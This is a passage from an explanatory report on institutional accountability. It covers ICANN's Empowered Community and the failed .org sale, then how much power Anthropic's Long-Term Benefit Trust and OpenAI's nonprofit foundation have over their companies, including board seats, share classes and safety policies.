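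The process was once only advisory. In 2010 the first panel to rule on a claim found that ICANN had broken its own rules by refusing to create .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, but that the ruling did not bind the board. ICANN approved .xxx the following year anyway. Rulings have been binding since 2016, and if the board rejects one, the claimant who won can ask a court to enforce it.

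A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that ICANN suspend a decision, but the bylaws do not authorize the panel to award damages or take the decision itself. For example, when the registry company Afilias challenged the auction of .web, the panel found in 2021 that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to rule on complaints about the winning bidder, and sent those complaints back to ICANN. The case took two and a half years, although the bylaws set a target of six months.

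ICANN pays the arbitrators, but claimants normally pay their own lawyers. Most claimants have been companies with a valuable domain ending at stake. The Empowered Community has never brought a case, although ICANN would cover all the costs and would have to comply within 30 days if it lost.

### Which powers has the community used?

The community has regularly used its power to approve changes to the fundamental bylaws. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* describes an early change, which moved complaints about ICANN's decisions to a new board committee. The community approved further changes in 2023. According to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), four groups approved another set that July, on how ICANN's customers oversee its technical work. The board could not have made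 any of these changes alone. But it proposed all of them, after public consultation, so they are little evidence of how the community would fare in a dispute with the board.

Both disputes so far have been about the reviews that ICANN's bylaws require, in which community teams examine its accountability, security and handling of registration data at regular intervals. The last accountability review team reported in May 2020, and the board kept postponing the next review. In June 2025 the ALAC asked the other groups to join it in making the board reconsider. It needed one other group's support within 21 days and got none. According to btw.media, the ccNSO shared the ALAC's concern about the delays but thought the review system needed rethinking before another review started.

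In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw amendment suspending the duty to hold the reviews. ICANN (2026) had presented it as a temporary measure while the community discussed a better system. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) objected that the next accountability review might not start for another 27 months and might not report before September 2029, nine years after the last. It accused the board of using the amendment to legitimize delays that had already broken the bylaws, and of caring more about revenue from new domain endings.

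The ALAC then had seven days to find one supporter. The ASO consulted the communities around the five regional address registries, received no comments in favor of the petition, and declined to support it, according to its *Follow-up notice to the RIR community* (2026). The ccNSO also declined, and the GNSO and GAC did not offer support before the deadline. The petition lapsed on 8 June without a public forum or a vote.

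Wheeler, an ICANN employee who supports the Empowered Community's representatives, drafted the notice ending the process and told them that staff would send it for them the next day unless somebody objected. This was innocuous, since the community has no staff of its own and the notice only recorded a missed deadline. But the community relies on ICANN, the organization it oversees, for its paperwork and its postal address.

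### The sale of .org

Charities, campaign groups and many ordinary people use .org, which had more than ten million domain names in 2019. The Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, had run it since 2003. The registry's parent was the Internet Society, another nonprofit, which supports the development of internet standards and got most of its income from .org.

In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry's contract and removed a clause that had limited price increases to 10% a year. Nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments it had received opposed the change. That November the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry for $1.135 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm advised by Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN. Under the deal, the registry would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt.

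The Internet Society argued that an endowment would be safer than depending on a single business, and that Ethos would invest in .org. Opponents expected the new owner to raise prices, because a charity that has used one web address for twenty years cannot easily change it. They also feared that the owner would suspend names to please governments or businesses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and several nonprofit associations campaigned against the sale, and members of Congress wrote to ICANN. Esther Dyson, who had chaired ICANN's first board, helped found a cooperative that offered to run .org instead.

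In February 2020 Ethos responded by offering to bind itself with two promises in the registry's contract. Price increases would average no more than 10% a year for eight years, and a new Stewardship Council could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and user data. Neither promise satisfied the critics. Prices could still more than double in eight years (1.1 to the eighth power is 2.14), and the registry's board would have a say in who sat on the council.

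The registry's contract required ICANN's consent before the registry could change hands. ICANN asked for more information and repeatedly extended its deadline. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, demanded documents about the sale. On 15 April he wrote to ICANN, urging it to refuse consent. He criticized the secrecy around Ethos and its plans, questioned whether the registry could carry the debt, and reminded ICANN of its duties to the public under its articles of incorporation. He warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and the nonprofit community.

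ICANN's board was due to decide the next day but postponed the decision, and on 30 April it refused consent. It cited the debt, the registry's change from a nonprofit into a business answerable to investors, and doubts about whether the proposed safeguards would work. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never supposed to be. In this case ICANN was using a right that the registry had accepted by contract, though the worry is a fair one about ICANN in general.

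The Empowered Community did not stop the sale and had no direct way to, because it can block budgets, plans, bylaw changes and sales of ICANN's own assets, but not the transfer of a registry. Its member groups could have threatened to recall the board, but none of them petitioned for it. The Independent Review Process was too slow to help. The registrar Namecheap filed a claim in February 2020 about the removal of the price limits. In December 2022, more than two years after the sale fell through, a panel found that ICANN had broken its transparency rules.

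Formally, ICANN's board stopped the sale by using the contract's consent clause. The attorney general's influence on that decision is harder to establish. The board had been asking skeptical questions for months and might have refused anyway. But it postponed its decision immediately after his letter, discussed the letter in its reasons, and refused within about two weeks. He could also take ICANN to court, so approving the sale had become a serious legal risk. The letter was probably decisive, or close to it. The attorney general's office later negotiated an agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring.

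### Too few insiders, or too many votes?

Most internet users have never heard of the groups that oversee ICANN on their behalf. The ALAC petitioned on behalf of "more than six billion individuals", almost none of whom took part. Other groups have money at stake. The registries and registrars in the GNSO pay the fees that provide most of ICANN's income, and ICANN's contracts govern their businesses. An outsider who wants to use the community's powers must first persuade one of the five groups, under that group's own rules.

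The usual reply, which btw.media also gives, is that several groups with different interests are much harder to capture than one. This is a good answer to the fear that registrars or governments might seize the board, but it is less convincing about interests that all the insiders share, such as avoiding trouble. The election of 2000 was open to nearly anyone online, but so few people voted that it was hard to claim it represented the world's users either. Bernstein's question of who belongs to a private body's community has no clear answer in ICANN's case.

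Both of the ALAC's challenges failed before a final vote because none of the four other groups supported them. The ALAC had only a week to find a supporter in 2026, but it had three weeks in 2025 and still found none. Critics also say that the thresholds are too high for anyone to reach. Requiring four votes out of five does favor the board, but a lower threshold for the final vote would not have changed the result of either challenge.

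Defenders of the system say it works mainly by deterrence. The NTIA hoped the community would rarely, if ever, need its strongest powers. Directors who know they can lose their seats may consult more carefully, but nobody can measure how often this happens. The long delay in the accountability reviews suggests that the threat does little against gradual neglect, because a postponed review rarely angers several groups at once.

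btw.media concludes that the Empowered Community is better suited to stopping extreme misconduct than to everyday accountability, and suggests a public hearing before a petition needs its second supporter. That would be cheap, and it would at least have made the other groups discuss the ALAC's complaints in the open. It would not have given them a vote on .org. To block a decision of that kind, the community would need a power over major contracts, which the board would have to propose.

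## What does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust control, and who can override it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but the board and the employees can together block its choice for one of them. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, seven co-founders have controlled the election of the other three directors, so the seat subject to that block could determine who has a majority. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, and a large enough shareholder vote can end it without its consent.

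### The design of 2023

When Anthropic presented the trust in September 2023, it argued that customers, workers and suppliers can demand terms that make up for the harm a company does them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on the public, good and bad. Its directors may take the public into account, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a shareholder with no financial stake in its profits.

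The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. It shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

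Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic. The public has no vote, but a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year.

The trust acts through its Class T stock, which at first let it elect only some of the directors. The number grew as time passed and Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic promised the trust would elect a majority within four years. It increased the trust's power gradually because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement and thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult.

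Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. Because the trust was experimental, Anthropic included a way for stockholders to override the trustees. Most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without that agreement. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

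### Was the trust powerless?

In 2023, Anthropic published neither the size of those supermajorities nor the trust agreement. A 2024 blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, listed all the public information about the trust and traced it to three sources. The concern was that if a few large stockholders could reach the threshold, they could take away the trust's right to elect directors once it elected some they disliked.

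The same blogger then got the company's charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The blogger found only one moderately important thing, the voting thresholds for changing the trust. The blogger's other concerns remained, though finding nothing worse was mildly reassuring.

Until November 2025, shareholders could change the trust's provisions in two ways, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and the non-voting preferred stock. The other required separate majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred stock. The second may have been easier because the founders and their main investors could act without winning over everyone else.

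By October 2026, Anthropic's charter contained no way for stockholders to override the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October, more than three years after announcing the trust, as an exhibit to its application to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it next to a second agreement, among the founders.

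The critics of 2024 were right about the secrecy. Their suspicion that the trust had no power looks less plausible now that it has elected directors to most board seats and the threshold for ending it has risen.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the company and some existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes in a structure that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "novel".

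| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors, with an extra approval step for one seat | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| A | The public, the founders, employees and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
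| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The percentages in the table are for the general vote, in which the trust takes no part. The trust elects its directors in a separate vote where it is the only voter. The founders therefore cannot choose the whole board, even though they hold a majority in the general vote. Nor can the trust use its majority on the board to win a shareholder vote, such as one on a merger.

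According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic under contracts that give them other rights, for example over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner notes that having these rights is not evidence that either company has used them to pressure Anthropic.

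Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The data analysis company Palantir has a similar arrangement. Anthropic's founders own too little of the company to stay in control without one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held about 2%, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported.

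The seven members of the founders' company are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder, is not a member (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The members decide by majority, so four people can cast 50.1% of the vote. If they cannot form a majority, their Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public decides the matter.

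New issues of stock do not dilute the founders' share of the Class F vote. Their share also does not depend on their wealth, which matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could part with 98% of that stock and keep the same say over the vote. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no such condition.

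Rijo found that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities that own Anthropic stock, under proxies they cannot revoke. Employees, by contrast, lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

### The fourth seat

The trust elects four of Anthropic's directors, three of them without anyone's approval. The fourth holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes the director who holds it without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse consent and put the matter to the employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by TechCrunch, describes this as the board's check on the trust.

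One seat gives the trust its majority. Without it, the trust and the founders would have three directors each.

Suppose the trustees believed Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model. They could not forbid the release, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could urge their four directors to stop it, and replace any who refused. The trustees could install three replacements on their own. For the fourth, the committee could object and the employees, many of whom own stock whose value might depend on the release, would vote. If the employees backed the sitting director, the trustees would have three reliable votes out of seven.

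The employees can produce this result without installing anyone, either by keeping a director whom the trustees want to remove or by rejecting a new one and leaving the seat empty. An empty seat could help the founders because, under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on the board. If the directors had split three to three, Amodei would have decided the matter, unless he had a conflict of interest.

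This probably explains why *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The founders' Class F share makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which do not require such companies to have independent directors choose their nominees. Holding the share does not by itself give the founders control of the committee, and who sits on it may matter more than the 50.1%.

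The 凤凰网 report also compares the employees' vote to the role OpenAI's staff played in Sam Altman's return. Anthropic has written a version of that influence into its rules. This is an improvement in one way, because a vote is more orderly than hundreds of people threatening to resign. But employees profit from the company, and the trust was meant to represent people who don't.

### What would it take to end the trust?

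According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until 85% of common stockholders vote to end it, or until the trustees decide to give it up and the board approves. Fortune reported that Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because the trust can be ended in these ways.

The report does not specify whether the founders' Class F share counts toward the 85%. This makes a large difference to the arithmetic.

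If it counts, the founders start with 50.1 points and need another 34.9. Class A holders have 49.9 points, so the founders must win just under 70% of the Class A vote. Each of the seven founders already owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of about 1.7 billion. A price of $83 a share and a market value of about $1.5 trillion imply 18 billion shares in all, of which roughly 12 billion are Class A. The founders therefore hold about 14% of the Class A stock and would need about 65% of the remaining Class A votes.

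If only Class A shares count, the founders have 14% of the votes and need another 71 points, so they would have to win 83% of the votes held by others. That would be difficult in a company with public shareholders, some of whom never vote.

The employees' Class E votes don't count toward either total, though many employees also own Class A shares. So the founders and employees could end the trust by themselves only if the employees held a very large part of the Class A stock. They could contest the designated seat much more easily.

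If the Class F share counts, investors could not end the trust against the founders' wishes, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. If it does not count, investors would need 85% of the Class A vote, which is currently almost every share that the founders do not own. That protection would weaken as the founders gave their stock away. After donating 80% of it, they would have about 3% of the Class A shares, and the other holders could reach 85% with 88% of their own votes. The outcome would then depend partly on who voted the donated shares, so proxies like Amodei's are more important than they look.

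Unlike the founders of the invented company Brackwater, Anthropic's founders cannot end the trust alone under either reading of the rule. But they are well placed to start a campaign to end it, and nobody is likely to end it without them as long as they keep most of their stock.

### Who can enforce the agreement, and what do trustees learn?

The trust's lawyers, led by John Morley of Yale Law School, wrote in 2023 that Anthropic could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the passage and calls it puzzling. The company the trustees oversee and those stockholders can take them to court, but the passage does not give that power to the people the trust is supposed to benefit. If the trustees neglected the mission to please Anthropic, the company would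 have no reason to sue them, and investors would have even less.

A shareholder who wants to sue Anthropic's directors over how they balance profit and public benefit must own 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so the listing allows many more investors to sue.

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major events. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the older charter required at least five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the company's votes. By October 2026, the list also included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to somebody else. loops assumes the purpose is to let the trust act through its directors before the deal closes. Five days is a short time to understand a merger, agree on a response and replace directors.

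Most of the danger to the public would come from releasing a model to customers rather than selling the model itself, and Anthropic's 2024 safety policy dealt with releases separately. If the chief executive and the company's safety officer decided to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their reasoning and reports with the board and the trust before releasing it. This requirement was in a company policy, so Anthropic could change it more easily than the charter.

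It is still unclear who would make the final decision on a dangerous release. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such decisions to the board. If the chief executive can release a model without asking the directors, even a trust with four loyal directors might learn of the release too late.

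### The trustees

Since December 2023 the trust has been at least one trustee short for nearly all of the time.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Robinson and Christiano | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves for the US government's AI Safety Institute | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
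| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| June 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 at most |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins; Cuéllar is gone by the 26th | 4 |

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was a trustee for at most about nine months. Anthropic had welcomed him for his ability to work across law, government and universities. Of the first five trustees, only Shah remains. The other three trustees are Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

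The present trustees still choose new ones by majority vote, according to Zinner, and must tell the nominating committee of Anthropic's board in advance. They can renew each other's terms without limit. Anthropic therefore has much less say over its trustees than Meta has over the Oversight Board's trustees. But Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first group, which he thought might either preserve the company's mission or compromise the trustees' independence.

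Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support him. Christiano was the only AI safety specialist among the original trustees, and no trustee since April 2024 has had a comparable background, although Anthropic's filing still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise. Bernanke knows a great deal about crises and Fontaine about war, but neither can easily tell whether Anthropic's engineers have tested a model properly. The trustees have no publicly known expert staff, so they presumably have to rely on what the company tells them.

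### The directors it elected

The trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. It was due to elect its first in 2023 but did so only in May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. In November 2024, at the last stage of the original schedule, it gained the right to elect three of the board's five directors, but it had elected only one. It elected its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025.

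In February 2026 the board grew to seven seats, and the number held by the trust's appointees rose to four. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined that month. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trust, but loops worked out by elimination that Liddell must hold one of its seats. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. The trust had held the right to appoint a majority since November 2024, seventeen months earlier.

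The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The board then had six members: three elected by the trust, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects most of the board.

A five-month vacancy on the board is hard to excuse when it takes away the trust's majority just as the company is rewriting its charter and preparing to sell shares to the public. Filling a seat does take time, because the trustees need people who understand large companies and have no conflict of interest, and most qualified people in the industry have money in Anthropic or one of its rivals.

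The directors the trust chose have mostly run or financed large companies. This is a reasonable background for the role, and people who have managed thousands of employees may be harder to intimidate. But there is no public case of the trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting the founders, so outsiders cannot tell whether these directors would put the mission first in a dispute with Amodei.

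### The safety policy of February 2026

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause their development until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what other companies did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a weaker version that dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving their safety. Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors went ahead.

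The argument has some merit. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, those companies might build the most advanced models. But everybody knew in 2023 that Anthropic had competitors, and the promise was supposed to hold even when keeping it put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

Little is known about what the trust did. The earlier version of the policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. Neither they nor Anthropic have published what they advised. They may have supported the change, or opposed it and lost. The directors they had elected did not become a majority until seven weeks later. If the trust had filled its seats on schedule, it might have been able to block the new policy.

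Under the new policy, the trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai. A review could help trustees who are not AI experts, but they would still have to act on it through the board.

### Can founder control protect the mission?

Founder control was defended on safety grounds from the start. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) described the special share as a way to safeguard the company's safety mission once it had public investors. In their letter to those investors, the founders reserved the right to move more slowly if safety required it, even at a cost to the business. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that their example was a model they had first held back from wide release because it was too good at hacking. Holding back a model might be harder for a company whose shareholders could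 vote out its managers.

A takeover is a more extreme version of the same problem. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He said Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company. Anthropic can consider more than the price because it is a public benefit corporation. The Class F share is another obstacle, because no buyer can win a general shareholder vote while the founders are united against the bid.

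The trust would have given less protection without the founders' Class F share, because public investors would then elect three directors, decide on mergers, and might even assemble the 85% needed to end the trust. On this argument, the founders and the trust are allies, because the founders' share protects the trust from the investors who would most want to end it.

This argument is persuasive about outside investors, but it assumes the founders will not become the problem. The trust exists partly because even well-meaning founders may want to cut corners when a rival is ahead. The February policy change was the founders' decision as much as anyone's, and it came nine months before the listing, when there were no public shareholders to force it on them. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing. He noted that the founders regard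 self-improving AI as central to their business, and that Anthropic will slow down its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does.

Vonk objects that the structure leaves seven founders and five trustees in charge of a system that millions of people use, with governments as the only remaining check. That description is fair, though shareholders would be a poor substitute if they mainly wanted faster growth. It might have been better to let the trust choose all the directors and give the founders a veto over takeovers. The founders could then have protected the company from investors without choosing three directors or having a way to contest a fourth.

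The founders can choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网, and it ends when too few of them remain. Public shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the trust would be the only body left with special power over the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Trustees would continue to choose their successors, and the public would still have no vote on who they are.

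## What does OpenAI's nonprofit control, and who can hold it to its mission?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a committee of its board can stop the company from releasing a model. If the Foundation neglects its mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take it to court. But in September 2026 nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

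### A charity that needed investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this purpose and a clause ruling out "the private gain of any person". The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Musk left the board in 2018.

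The directors soon concluded that donations would not cover their plans. In 2019, they moved the business and all its staff into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, so that they could take $1 billion from Microsoft. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit.

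OpenAI warned investors that it might be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, but it could not choose or remove the nonprofit's directors, who on paper had unusual freedom to protect the mission.

### November 2023

The board used that power on 17 November 2023. It had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the other four members told Altman they were dismissing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only moments before the announcement.

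Safety was probably part of the reason, since some directors thought Altman was turning research into products too quickly and telling them too little. They learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked him.

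Investors and senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November the board named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

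The next day 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft received the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

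The directors kept all their legal rights during those five days. Nobody could vote them out, and they could have stayed in charge of a company with almost no staff. Fried and Reiter see the episode as a warning to investors.

Because directors choose their own successors, the settlement had lasting effects. Of the ten directors in September 2026, only Altman and D'Angelo had served before the crisis. The other eight joined later, knowing what had happened when the board dismissed its chief executive.

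### The plan to give up control

In September 2024, news outlets reported that Altman wanted to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) without a profit cap and would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own a minority stake and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough capital, and the investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

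OpenAI could not do this on its own because a charity's assets must serve its purpose. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both had a say. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October 2024. She later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms.

In May 2025 OpenAI reversed its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter that its board had made the decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The company still planned to remove the profit cap. Not For Private Gain objected that the nonprofit would have less power as a controlling shareholder than as a manager. The nonprofit had managed the old subsidiary directly, whereas the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have no duty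 to put the mission ahead of investors.

The two states then spent five months negotiating. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions the states obtained before the deal closed on 28 October 2025, and compares the result with what came before.

| | Company of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Company since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints all directors and can block certain decisions |
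| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best, a balance | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the nonprofit |

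The last row shows a large loss for the nonprofit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to sell AGI at all. Under the new agreement, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032. Still, two state officials had made OpenAI abandon a plan it had called necessary, something nobody had managed to do to Meta.

### How the Foundation controls the company

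The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the company is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, a single Class N share is enough to appoint them, so the Foundation's control does not depend on how much of the company it owns.

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is shrinking. In October 2025 it owned 26%, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the older shares were worth $730 billion, and the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% (26% times 730/852), worth about $190 billion.

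The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution. Delaying one model by a few weeks would hardly affect the share price in 15 years, but repeatedly delaying models might.

Critics also think the nonprofit sold its old rights too cheaply. Mowshowitz argued before the deal closed that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the company, Transformer reported. The strength of his argument depends partly on the details of the warrant and the old profit caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

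The Foundation can remove the company's directors at any time, but shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Fried and Reiter say this vote excludes the Foundation's shares, while Not For Private Gain describes it as a vote of all shareholders.

At the stakes held in October 2025, the first version would require about 49 of the 74 percentage points that the Foundation did not own. The second would require nearly 67 of those 74 points if the Foundation opposed removal. In either case, removal would need Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders held only 47 points.

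Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has little effect, since the Foundation can immediately fill the seats with people it chooses. They are probably right about a single dispute. But a director who expects to lose the seat after an unpopular decision may be less willing to make it, and a third of the board faces that risk each year.

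Besides its power over appointments, the Foundation must give written approval before the company can change its mission, sell important assets, issue more Class N stock or amend its governance guidelines. The company also needs approval to issue most new stock that could carry a vote on directors. The company's board makes other decisions, such as what to charge, whom to lobby and which products to build, and has a PBC's usual duty to balance the mission against other interests.

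### The mission-only rule and the safety committee

The company's charter makes an exception for "safety and security issues", on which directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. Directors cannot be held liable for complying. For example, if they delayed a profitable model because it might help people build weapons, investors could not win damages for the lost sales.

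The rule could be very broad. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to involve safety and security issues. The rule clearly covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it separates safety decisions from business ones. Releasing a model before its safety tests are finished should count as a safety decision. Cutting the safety team's computing budget to serve more customers might count as an ordinary business decision, though it could do more damage than the early release.

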